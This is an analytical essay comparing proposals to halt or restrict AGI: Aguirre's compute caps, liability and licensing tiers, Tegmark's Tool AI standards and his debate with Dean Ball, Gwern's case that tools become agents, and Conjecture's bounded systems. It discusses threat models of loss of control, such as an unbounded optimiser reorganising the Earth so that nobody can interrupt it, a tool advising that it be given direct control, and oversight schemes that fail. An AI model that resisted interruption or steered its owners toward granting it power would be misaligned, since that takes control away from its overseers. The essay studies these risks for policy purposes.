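Aguirre proposes introducing the caps in stages. The US government would ask companies to stop training runs above the limit, then require registration and chip controls within about a year. It would negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing, and a new agency like the IAEA would oversee it. In the last stage, large computations would also need the agency's permission. He expects this to involve only a handful of companies, because one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them.

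The obvious objection is that somebody gains the power to switch off any large computer cluster. Aguirre answers part of it by letting governors see only usage figures, not the data or the models. He also suggests dividing the power among several governors. If a cluster needs signatures from five of seven governors to keep running, any three can stop it, but one or two can't. He concedes that inside a country this looks a lot like nationalising computation, but he considers it safer than governments merging with the leading companies and nationalising the AI itself. That may be right, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who want neither.

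Aguirre thinks the caps can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but he concedes that they are unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless governments set them quite low. He also concedes that better algorithms could require lower caps over time.

The operating cap seems especially loose. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs up to 10^16 FLOP per second to generate text at human speed, so a cap of 10^20 would allow 10,000 copies to run at once. He also wrote in 2023 that many expert-level systems running in parallel and sharing what they know would probably amount to a highly superhuman system. Fewer copies of a reasoning model would fit under the cap, but a company might still stay below both caps and build something close to what they are supposed to prevent.

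### Strict liability for the dangerous combination

Aguirre relies on liability to discourage AGI while legislators work on regulation. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, and he suspects there is less time than that. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, so a legislature could clarify and raise the standard quickly.

In the United States, a victim normally has to show that a company was at fault. For systems strong in all three properties, Aguirre wants strict liability, which makes a developer responsible for harm even if it was careful. American law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. He would add joint and several liability, so that victims could claim against any company in the chain that produced the system, and those companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally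 liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could also order a company to stop a dangerous project before anyone is harmed.

A developer can return to the ordinary standard by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is safe and controllable. An agency, or an auditor it has credentialed, has to approve the argument. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one built for a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks, which is close to a task bound. A passive system must have very little ability to act without direct human control, "even under modest modification", so a chatbot that any programmer could turn into an agent would not qualify.

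Aguirre also provides an exemption that is much easier to obtain. A model escapes strict liability if its computation stays below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps (10^26 FLOP or less in training), and the developer only has to submit credible estimates. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork. But the exemption would also cover a company that found a way to build AGI using less computation than the threshold. The caps would not stop that company either, leaving only his tiered standards, which depend on capability.

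Aguirre acknowledges that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks to the public. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and executives confident that their system will work may not worry much about the penalties for failure. Liability probably has the most effect on systems near the line, where a company can reduce a system's autonomy or scope with little loss and gain considerable legal protection.

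### The tiers and where real systems fall

Aguirre's fourth measure is a licensing system with five risk tiers. The requirements rise with the number of properties in which a system is strong.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
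| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, and independent audits in which testers attack the system with and without access to its internals |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | A national authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus controllability, cybersecurity, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
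| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The invoice checker from the earlier permit example would be in RT-0, and the general agent in RT-3. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in RT-1. Its developer could train it without telling anyone and might need a safety case before releasing it. AlphaFold is also far below the computation caps, since Aguirre says it used a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He would not rely on computation alone for risky subjects, and suggests a higher tier for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive.

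GPT-4 is general but, by Aguirre's ratings, neither autonomous nor expert-level, so it is also in RT-1. Among the general systems, o3 is the hardest to classify. It has expert-level intelligence and presumably GPT-4's generality, which puts it in RT-2 as long as it stays passive. But scaffolding could turn it into an agent. If a regulator thought this was easy, o3 would move to RT-3 and need the full guarantee before release.

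This matters most for models whose developers publish the weights. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that if a model is widely available, users will remove any safeguard they can. So a developer couldn't get such a model into a lower tier by adding a refusal to act autonomously. The permit would effectively cover the product on sale, the underlying model, and everything people could easily build from it.

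Counting properties produces some odd results. MuZero, a game-playing program, is both general and expert-level on Aguirre's lists, so it belongs in RT-2 and needs registration, while GPT-4 does not need to be registered. A regulator would want to weigh how general and how capable a system is, and on what kind of task, before applying the table.

Aguirre's proposal also differs from ControlAI's condition in what a developer has to prove. The safety cases in RT-2 and RT-3 put a limit on the chance of major harm and do not require a complete list of what the system can do. Aguirre says a guarantee should give the probability of an event and a reason to believe that figure, much like the failure rates nuclear engineers have for pumps and valves. For a general agent, the reason would be the difficult part, and he hopes mathematical proof will eventually supply it.

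### How far the plan forbids AGI

One of Aguirre's chapters ends under the heading "we must not build AGI". He describes his four measures as a way to implement and maintain a prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence. On the essay's home page, he offers "a concrete proposal to prevent AGI from being built". The campaign site, Keep the Future Human, more broadly opposes building AI to replace humans.

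Yet Aguirre's table prohibits only RT-4. A system in RT-3 is AGI by his own definition of the tier, and its developer may release it with a sufficient safety case. He allows this partly because he expects nobody to produce such a safety case soon. It must show alignment with human values, and in 2023 he wrote that researchers have no method, even in theory, to make an AI system reliably care about what people care about. RT-3 is therefore a de facto ban on releasing AGI, and the chapter heading makes clear that he intends this. He also hopes liability will deter companies from developing full AGI until they can make it trustworthy and controllable.

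The rule is less clear for training. Aguirre writes in the text that the strictest tier should require quantitative guarantees before development. In his table, however, a developer needs only an approved safety and security plan to train AGI below the caps, and does not need the guarantee until deployment. Under the table's version, a company could lawfully train an AGI and keep it in the laboratory, and perhaps use it for its own AI research if the law did not count internal use as deployment. Aguirre warns elsewhere that building systems first and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe is dangerous, because of the pressure to use them and the temptation to steal them. A legislature that shared this worry would have to require the guarantee before training.

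A safety case would also not answer one of his main arguments. In 2023 Aguirre argued that if one company or country had a superhuman system that obeyed its operators perfectly, rival governments would see it as a threat to their existence and try to obtain or destroy it. He thought no existing institution could hold such a system without inviting attack. In 2025 he again listed war between great powers among the likely results of AGI, along with massive disruption, loss of control and a runaway to superintelligence. Better proof of controllability might make this problem worse, because rivals would have more reason to fear a system that its operators could reliably control. The case for stopping AGI therefore rests on politics as well as on what engineers can demonstrate, and only the exit condition reflects this.

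Under Aguirre's proposal, no safety case can permit superintelligence unless there is an agreement to lift the caps. He compares a person controlling such a system to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two operate at such different speeds and scales that "control" would mean nothing. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. As he roughly states it, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom.

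The law supports the conclusion less than it appears to, because people often control complicated things by restricting what those things can do, which leaves fewer degrees of freedom to manage. Aguirre says only that the conclusion "approaches" a mathematical fact, and he holds out some hope for carefully constructed systems of a different kind.

### What would reopen the gates

ControlAI seeks a 20-year halt, while Aguirre sets no end date. In 2023 he called for an indefinite limit and said that humanity should not develop superhuman general-purpose AI, "Not now, perhaps not ever". The international agency could lower the caps if better algorithms made that necessary, or raise them if it judged this safe, for instance because developers could offer provable guarantees. He accepts that people may eventually choose to create a genuinely controllable AGI, or even to let machines run the world,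 but he wants them to decide with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after a global discussion that includes the people companies now leave out.

The exit is therefore partly scientific and partly political. Scientists could tell whether a guarantee was sound, but it is unclear who would decide that the world had discussed the question enough. In practice, the signatory governments probably would.

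The pause could also end in its early stage for a reason unrelated to safety. When the United States asked its companies to pause, it would tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not take similar steps. This threat gives those countries a reason to cooperate. But if China refused, the American pause could end with nobody knowing any more about how to control AGI than before. This is one reason why Aguirre's plan needs less political will than *A Narrow Path*, which he also endorses, and why it could fail sooner.

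### The industry that would remain

Aguirre would keep what he calls "Tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use, rather than AI that rivals or replaces them. It includes narrow expert systems, general models that give answers without acting, and general systems at human level. Developers could also combine several components, some of them ordinary software, in a way that lets people follow what passes between them. The combined system might be general and highly capable, although no single part would be close to AGI.

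Aguirre argues that AI would still be an enormous industry if model size were limited. Training and running smaller models would take huge numbers of specialised chips, and companies that could no longer compete on size would compete on quality and specialisation. A developer might use half of its computation for general training and half for making the model excel in a narrow field. He finds it baffling that venture capitalists would want AGI, since an AGI company could take over the business of every start-up they had funded.

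Aguirre also thinks that businesses have barely begun to use the models they have. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. This is one economist's remark, not a modeled forecast, but the argument does not need it to be exactly right. The caps would allow models well beyond GPT-4, so the tool industry would start with more advanced models than Webb had in mind.

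Aguirre proposes an American "Apollo project" for secure and controllable AI in place of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Government would be a large customer, paying for chip security, methods of proving properties of software, rewrites of existing programs in verifiably secure form, and scientific research with AI tools.

Aguirre admits that halting AGI would delay cures for diseases, but he argues that waiting is reversible, unlike rushing. If AGI has benefits that tools cannot provide, people can build it later, once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy them. How many people miss out depends on the length of the wait. Someone who is 60 and ill might reasonably value an earlier cure more than a 20-year-old would, and an indefinite halt gives that person no date by which to expect one. Still, if Aguirre is even roughly right about the risk of losing control,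 that person also has a lot to lose from rushing.

Aguirre's argument about jobs relies on models by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators. In these models, wages rise at first as machines take over parts of jobs, because workers become more productive. Once machines can do too much of the work, productivity keeps growing but wages collapse, since employers can replace people entirely. Aguirre concludes that closing the gates would let productivity grow without wages collapsing. He still expects many workers to lose their jobs over a period of years, and thinks governments will probably need to provide some form of universal basic income or assets.

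That conclusion needs an extra assumption, because Korinek's result depends on how much of the economy's work machines can do, while Aguirre's tiers limit how many abilities a single system can combine. A thousand narrow tools, each in RT-1 and excellent at one task, might together automate as much office work as one AGI, so wages could fall even if every tool satisfied its tier.

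## Max Tegmark's Tool AI standards

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants roughly the industry that Aguirre describes, but without the computation caps. Each country would write safety standards for AI, as it does for aircraft and medicines, and companies could sell anything that met them. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, argued that such standards would allow useful tools but hold back AGI, because nobody can show that an AGI would stay under human control. He wrote the essay in October 2024 to rebut people who thought the United States should build AGI before China did.

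### Why he expects both countries to lose the race

Tegmark attacks a strategy that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls an "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, block its rivals' access to them and build powerful AI quickly. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals preferred joining to competing.

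Tegmark replies that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, whereas both sides lose a "suicide race" as soon as either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because somebody will probably build AGI before anybody can control it. He defines AGI, following the AI researcher Shane Legg, as AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. His argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, as long as it arrives before the means to control it.

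He gives several reasons for expecting that order. Most work on aligning language models trains them not to produce harmful answers, which he thinks does little to address any goals they may have. He also expects the first AGI to be a language model with scaffolding, and says research on controlling such hybrids barely exists. He challenged readers who disagreed to publish a plan.

Two readers proposed plans for making AGI safe. The first would train a model on large synthetic datasets that illustrate human values, before the model became capable enough to fool its evaluators. Tegmark answered that this plan contained no theorem, proof or numerical limit on risk. The reader agreed, but thought that several imperfect safeguards together could make an AGI safe enough. The second would make an agent check its plans against a written constitution before any action with major consequences. He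 conceded that a plan is only the start of a safety case, and thought that a sane world would forbid the launch of AGI until researchers had tested such methods in closed environments. Though fairly hopeful about alignment, he accepted the idea of a standard for release, and differed from Tegmark mainly in how soon he expected a developer to meet it.

### Whether each country would stop on its own

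Tegmark thinks the United States and China could each forbid uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest, without first signing a treaty. An American company that built such a system would disempower the American government, and a Chinese company would do the same to the Communist Party. Regulators in the two countries would then compare and harmonise their standards, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and the two governments would press the rest of the world to follow.

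Several readers of *The Hopium Wars* doubted this. One pointed out that racing could still make sense for a country that was sure its rival would race, even if the risk of an AI takeover was high. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government values the outcomes at 100 if both countries keep to tools, 150 if it alone gets an AGI that it controls, 20 if only its rival does, and 0 if anyone loses control. Suppose also that any race has a 90% chance of ending in loss of control, and that two racing countries are equally likely to finish first.

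| | Rival keeps to tools | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps to tools | 100 | 2 |
| Government races | 15 | 8.5 |

If the rival keeps to tools, racing is foolish, because it gives up a payoff of 100 for a 10% chance of 150. If the rival races, keeping to tools yields a 10% chance of 20, while joining the race yields a 10% chance of 85, the average of 150 and 20. Joining is then better unless it raises the risk of losing control from 90% to about 98%. It might raise the risk that much, since Tegmark expects both sides to cut corners, but the margin is thin.

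Tegmark said that self-interest had not yet worked because American and Chinese leaders had not understood the payoffs. In the example, both governments understand the payoffs perfectly but may still race, because each also needs to know what the other is doing. A reader made the related point that either country could hold its companies to safety standards while its military secretly worked on AGI. National standards could therefore be a good first step for both countries, but they would need something like the inspections that ControlAI and Aguirre propose.

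Tegmark later offered an anecdote as evidence of Chinese self-interest. In a debate that Liron Shapira hosted and transcribed as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he said Elon Musk had told him about warning senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would run the country in place of the Party. By Tegmark's account, China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The story is second-hand, and rules for companies would reveal little about a military laboratory.

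### Tools defined by control

Tegmark defines Tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". His examples include AI for scientific research, self-driving cars and personalised education. The safety standards would be tiered, with few rules for low-risk tools and many for those that could do great harm. For AGI, he wants companies to give a quantitative safety guarantee, as builders of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He says AGI deployment would be "paused" until a company could provide one, in the same sense that sales of an unapproved drug are. He also considers AGI dangerous enough for the standards to cover its development.

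As in the permit example, a regulator applying this standard could stop AGI without mentioning it, because no developer can yet show that people would control such a system. Tegmark confirmed in the comments that a system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the standard and that its release would be prohibited. The standard is therefore a de facto ban until the science of control catches up. The ban could end under the standard's own definition, since an AGI that people could demonstrably control would count as a tool. In one comment, Tegmark wrote of the United States and China building "increasingly powerful yet controllable tool AGI".

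One reader objected that most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing by itself, and that "controllable AI" just renamed what researchers already called safe or aligned AI. Tegmark does depart from the ordinary meaning of "tool". According to Newsio's *Dangerous proposition top scientists warn of out of control AI* (2025), he allows a tool to have "some agency", as a self-driving car does, provided that its makers can give very reliable guarantees of control. Aguirre counts autonomy as one of the properties that make a system risky, whereas it does not matter under Tegmark's definition as long as control is assured.

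Another reader of *The Hopium Wars* said that the definition begs the question, which is partly right. If tools are controllable by definition, the statement "tools are controllable" gives no information about any particular product. The reader accepted that people can control AlphaFold because it works in a very narrow domain. He was unsure about an assistant that manages someone's daily tasks, which many people want, and thought the definition just led back to the existing argument about how risky such assistants are.

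A circular definition of this kind is still useful in law. Food regulations include "safe to eat" among their requirements, yet they give an inspector something to check and make the restaurant responsible for passing. The circularity causes trouble when Tegmark uses "tool" to reassure people about what would remain on the market. He says that people could do almost everything they now want from AI with tools, and that AGI would add little for the present. This is true for AlphaFold, but for a general assistant it depends on a test that nobody has passed, so he cannot both insist on the guarantee and count the assistant's benefits in advance.

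Tegmark applies his standard inconsistently to military AI. He calls today's military AI a tool because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. But AI companies do not want to lose control of theirs either, and he doesn't accept that as evidence that they will keep it. By his own standard, a targeting system would need a guarantee that it will stay under control before anyone could call it a tool.

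Another reader asked where OpenAI's reasoning model o1 would fit. It seemed hard to give a confident numerical guarantee for o1, and harder for its successors, since their developers could no longer argue that they were too weak to be dangerous. Yet banning all these models would put a country at an economic disadvantage. Tegmark's best answer is probably his tiers, which would let a regulator accept weaker evidence of safety for systems that pose less risk. That would allow o1 and other chatbots at first but, as with ControlAI's condition, regulators would decide when the standard became a ban in practice.

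### Why tools turn into agents

In 2011, before Tegmark's essay, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best action for some purpose and displays it to a person. An agent would also carry out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always keep calculating an action separate from carrying it out, and that a system that only displayed its results would be far safer.

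Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement would not last. One of his two main reasons is that buyers prefer agents. People would rather be driven somewhere than given good directions. They also pay for speed, and a human who approves each step becomes a larger obstacle as the software improves. Suppose the software spends nine minutes on a task and a person spends one minute checking it. If the software becomes ten times faster, the task takes 1.9 minutes, and the person accounts for more than half of that. Further improvements in the software increase the incentive to remove the person.

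The checks may also become worse. Gwern gives the example of chess, where strong players once chose the moves and used computers to catch their blunders. By about 2007, human-computer teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes. In other kinds of work, people who rarely find an error stop looking closely and lose the skill needed to find one.

Gwern puts more weight on his other reason, that agents will be more intelligent than tools because the ability to act also makes a system better at answering questions. A program that can choose its own data will look for examples it handles badly instead of going through thousands that teach it nothing new. For example, programs trained only on records of human Go games could have serious trouble with "ladders", sequences of moves that are so bad in some positions that no competent human would play them. A program that plays its own games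 meets such positions and learns from them. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose only to answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

Language models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how a tool is trained. But Gwern was struck that GPT-3, trained only this way, could imitate agents quite well. An advice-only product can therefore contain much of what an agent needs.

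The remaining step is to add scaffolding, which can be a short piece of software that sends the model a goal and a list of available commands, such as searching the web or running code. The model replies with a command, and the software carries it out, returns the result and prompts the model for the next one, repeating until the job is done. The model's weights do not change. In Karnofsky's terms, the programmer has replaced "show the user" with "do it". The separability that made tools seem safe also makes them easy to convert into agents.

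Companies took this step quickly, and by 2026 they were selling agents that write and run code as ordinary products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial reason as Gwern, that users want agents. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one.

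The spread of agents is good evidence for the commercial half of Gwern's argument. It is weaker evidence that a law could not stop tools from becoming agents, because the companies that made the switch did not need approval. Gwern says that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Tegmark's standards are this kind of regulation, so Gwern's objection concerns how hard they would be to maintain.

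### Tegmark's reply and its limits

A commenter pointed Tegmark to a long series of arguments that tools only look safer than other AI. Tegmark answered that he had defined a tool as controllable, and that companies would have to show that their products were. If a tool becomes an agent that nobody can control, it no longer meets his definition and the company may not sell it.

This works logically, but it doesn't settle what a company has to show to get approval. A developer might demonstrate that a chatbot is controllable as sold, and a customer might then connect it to a browser and a payment card. To address such cases, the guarantee would have to extend to what customers could easily do with the product. Aguirre's definition of a passive system includes this, but Tegmark has no equivalent. Without one, the standard would cover agents that companies sell but might miss thousands that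 customers build themselves.

A guarantee that extended this far would affect most general models. Another reader warned that a helpful and harmless "superassistant" is one request away from writing code that ends the world. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban completely unrestricted superassistants, while allowing more limited ones that could still be extremely useful. He did not say where the limit would lie. An assistant that may write software can help build an uncontrolled agent, but a ban on writing software would remove one of the main reasons people buy assistants. A stricter standard would therefore fit his definition of a tool better, but fit less well with his promise that tools can do nearly everything.

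An assistant that only gives advice can still lead its users to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a separate short post, asks readers to imagine a tool told to find the best plan for some goal using its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing the owner has, so the best plan could be to give the tool direct control. The owner could refuse, but refusing would be harder if a competitor had accepted the same advice and was doing better.

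*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a different concern, that promoting tools while restricting agents could make the first powerful agents more dangerous. An "overhang" is capability that builds up unused and then becomes available all at once. On this view, tools would keep getting better at planning, and whoever eventually built an agent could give it an excellent planner from the start. The post suggests that the world might be safer if researchers built agents sooner and planning tools later.

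This is a fair criticism of Tegmark's recommendation to go "full steam ahead" with every tool. It is a weaker reason to accelerate agents, because that would give up the years in which researchers could learn to control them. The overhang also depends on somebody building the agent anyway. Tegmark could reduce it by putting the strongest planners in a high tier, even if they only gave advice. His definition allows this because it concerns control, not the form of the output.

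### Controlled tools in human hands

A tool that works exactly as its owner intends can still cause a disaster if the owner intends one. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that an AI that did nothing but answer questions correctly could give its operator decisive power over everybody else. In his definition, Tegmark requires that "we" control the AI but doesn't specify who "we" are.

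Tegmark replies that governments already restrict who may buy dangerous but controllable things, such as plastic explosives. He also supports a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. This is a reasonable answer to misuse by criminals and terrorists. A regulator could put an AI that designs DNA in a higher tier and license its users, much as ControlAI would limit access to a stronger AlphaFold.

A reader who worked on testing AI for biological risks thought this would be hard to enforce. He expected a dangerous biology assistant to need far less computation than an AGI, and laboratory equipment to keep getting cheaper. If so, a strict standard for commercial products would do little about a small group that trained its own model.

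Licensing works less well when the dangerous user is a government, because the government issues the licences. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* asked whether the United States could remain a democracy if its armed forces controlled superhuman AI, and another asked what would happen to checks and balances if the president did. Tegmark addressed a version of this worry when a reader compared the risk of extinction with that of permanent authoritarian rule. He replied that even someone who thought permanent tyranny much more likely should not want to build an AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. The two powers would instead keep improving their tools, and mutual deterrence would presumably still stop either from trying to conquer the other.

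That is a sound argument against AGI, but it doesn't show that tools would be safe in the hands of tyrants. Tegmark also says in Shapira's transcript that a country wins the race for economic, technological and military dominance with controllable tools. Deterrence could fail if one country's tools found all of another's submarines. A ruler with excellent surveillance tools would not need AGI to stay in power indefinitely. Tegmark's standards would leave these problems to ordinary politics and arms control.

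### The debate with Dean Ball

Shapira hosted a debate between Tegmark and Dean Ball about an October 2025 public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The podcast listing, Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), dates the episode to 21 November. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and helped write the American government's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser.

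Ball first argued that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it, and he expected the definition to cover systems that people would want. He imagined a future GPT-7 that had solved the great open problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences and become better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He thought such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers that Tegmark feared. In practice, he said, legislators would allow GPT-6 and declare GPT-7 too frightening.

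Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It would apply to any system that credible experts thought might cause harm, and would list outcomes that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. The company would have to show that its system would not cause them. If it could not do so convincingly, the regulator would tell it to come back when it could.

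Ball thought Tegmark's proposal asked companies to prove a negative. He said the Federal Aviation Administration does not ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. It asks for positive statements about parts, for instance that an engine's blades have a certain chemistry and meet a certain standard. He doubted that anyone could write such statements for systems that are "by their very nature extremely general". Tegmark replied that the government mainly wants an overall figure, such as the average number of flight hours between failures, and lets companies achieve it however they like.

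Ball and Tegmark disagreed less on this point than it sounded. If nobody can write positive safety statements about a very general system, it can't be approved under Tegmark's standard. Ball sees this as a reason not to adopt the standard, while Tegmark sees it as a reason not to release the system. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a fuller transcript, Tegmark says that medical AI, autonomous vehicles and other tools would flourish, but he thinks that "nobody would be able to make a safety case yet" for superintelligence. He would be content to wait 20 years for one.

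Ball also feared that interest groups would use the standard for their own ends. Unions and established businesses would address the approval body alongside safety experts, and might demand proof that a model would not eliminate any jobs. He expected that if the nine Supreme Court justices voted on whether a plausible GPT-7 would take over the world, all nine would say no. But he thought a panel of interest groups might block the same model if it voted on whether the model might be bad for the economy or dangerous in some vague way.

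Tegmark accepted that the process could become very political. He said he would be happy to start with one "very light requirement", that companies make a good quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the American government. This would keep unions and competitors from blocking models over jobs. The requirement is light only in that its text would be short. Ball's justices would approve a model if takeover seemed unlikely to them, whereas Tegmark would require the company to calculate the likelihood and defend it, so evidence that was enough for the justices could still fall short of his standard.

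Much depends on the number a regulator chooses, and Tegmark's and Ball's own estimates are far apart. Shapira asked each of them for the probability of catastrophe without further regulation. Tegmark said over 90% and cited a paper he wrote with three graduate students on "scalable oversight", in which weaker AIs help people supervise stronger ones. In the paper's most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. Ball said about 0.01%, but Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, reports that Ball later said he made the figure up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious.

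If Ball's figure covers ten years, as Shapira's question specified, it comes to about 0.001% a year. That is ten times the limit of 0.0001% a year for nuclear meltdowns that Tegmark cited in *The Hopium Wars*. In the debate, Tegmark instead cited a limit of one meltdown in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year, which Ball's guess would easily meet. A regulator who accepted Ball's estimate could therefore stop the whole industry or approve it, depending on which of Tegmark's two limits was in the rule.

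Ball would rather let standards develop from experience. Companies would release products, courts would make them pay for any harm, and governments would later turn the lessons into technical rules. Like Aguirre, he concedes that liability cannot deal with the worst cases, such as a pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damage. For known dangers of that kind, he prefers to regulate physical bottlenecks, such as laboratories that make DNA to order, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

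He also described how evidence had changed his mind. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, partly because it wasn't clear to him that larger models would have dangerous skills in biology or hacking. Then OpenAI released o1, which was much better at both because of its deliberate reasoning, and the next year he supported a narrower bill, SB 53. He told Tegmark that if credible people turned their worries about superintelligence into an evaluation, companies would probably run it without a law requiring it.

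Ball's change of mind counts in favour of his approach, because he responded quickly once he could see how a model might help somebody make a virus. But he could see this only after the model existed, and Tegmark objected, as Miotti does, that people cannot learn from an accident that nobody survives. Passing an evaluation would also fall short of the quantitative guarantee that Tegmark wants. Ball might answer that researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. He said that if only an officially approved group could do that work, it would become a monopoly or a global government cartel, which could also be dangerous. If Tegmark's standards cover development, the need to build first is a serious problem for him, because a company would need the guarantee before it had done the experiments that might supply it.

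Ball's worst fear is a tyranny in which a small group controls a powerful technology and most people have little say over their own lives. He thinks licensing makes this outcome more likely. Tegmark thinks a race to superintelligence would leave people with even less say, since machines could do every job and people would depend on handouts from a government or a technology company.

### Two camps in AI safety

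In a short post in 2025, Tegmark divided people who work on AI safety into two camps. Camp A thinks that superintelligence is inevitable, usually because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and concludes that their own company or country should build it first and safely. Camp B thinks that nobody should race to build it. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, and Camp B binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

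Tegmark noted that members of both camps, including Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The October 2025 statement separated the two camps. Tegmark says he personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did. He also warned against assuming that everyone who works for an AI company belongs to Camp A, since an employee of one leading company told him he would sign if he were not worried about his career.

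The division is useful because public debate often sorts people into those for AI and those against it, and Camp B includes many people who want a great deal of AI. But it doesn't fit Ball well. He opposes the ban, but his main arguments are about bad regulation and the concentration of power, and he does not want a particular company to reach superintelligence first. Some of Tegmark's earlier critics don't fit either. One wanted an internationally coordinated pause during which AI systems would do much of the safety research.

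Tegmark is more direct in this post than in 2024, when he wrote that AGI was "paused". He now describes drug approval rules as a strict ban on releasing any medicine that has not passed its trials, and says he wants the political will to ban superintelligence that is unsafe or that people don't want. He thinks the wording of the law can come later, once enough people agree that there should be one. He adds that experts still disagree about whether any superintelligence could ever meet the standards.

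## Cognitive Emulation and Bounded AI: bounds offered as a better design

Tegmark relies on regulators to keep uncontrollable systems off the market, while Conjecture and Convergence Analysis concentrated on designing an AI system whose limits people could know. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company, in 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. The company called its design Cognitive Emulation. Two years later, Mateusz wrote the Convergence Analysis post on Bounded AI, hoping that a useful and profitable bounded system might persuade the industry to give up the race to AGI. Both groups describe the danger in much the same way, and Mateusz took his description from Adam Shimi, an early Conjecture researcher.

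### Shimi's account of the danger

Shimi noticed that alignment researchers disagree about almost everything, yet their disaster scenarios have a similar shape. In Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), he called this shape "unbounded atomic optimization". Optimisation means pushing the world towards a chosen set of states. It is unbounded if the amount is finite but nobody knows its limit. "Atomic" comes from computing, where other programs cannot observe an atomic operation half-finished. Shimi uses it for a process that nobody can stop in practice, even if stopping it is physically possible.

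Suppose someone tells an AI to make sure that the United States produces 20 billion paperclips a year, which Shimi says is about twice the current number. The AI could reach this target by building more factories, but it also has to be certain of reaching it and staying there. With no limit on its effort, it would keep working to increase that certainty, for example by reorganising the Earth so that people cannot interfere with production. A better-worded goal might prevent this, but a limit on the AI's effort would prevent it without anyone having to word the goal perfectly.

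Shimi gives three reasons why people may be unable to interrupt such a process. Computers act faster than their supervisors, competition rewards developers who don't wait to understand their systems, and people find it hard to agree to stop. A company that builds a slow, well-understood system avoids the problems of speed and ignorance in its own product, but its rivals may still refuse to stop.

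### Conjecture's human-level systems

Conjecture's February 2023 post *Cognitive Emulation* states the aim as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Conjecture thought this far simpler than full alignment. It planned to use powerful systems limited to roughly human abilities to speed up research on aligning stronger ones.

Conjecture calls computation "Magic" when it works but nobody understands why. Developers of large neural networks gain new capabilities by adding more Magic. Conjecture wanted its systems to use as little Magic as possible, and to keep track of where it was, so that they would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

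Conjecture wanted cognitive emulation to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, not to simulate a brain, which would be another black box. A step could run on ordinary code or a neural network, as long as it gave the result that human reasoning would give and nothing unexplained happened in the background. Conjecture compared this with the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to label any code that lacks this protection, so reviewers know where to look.

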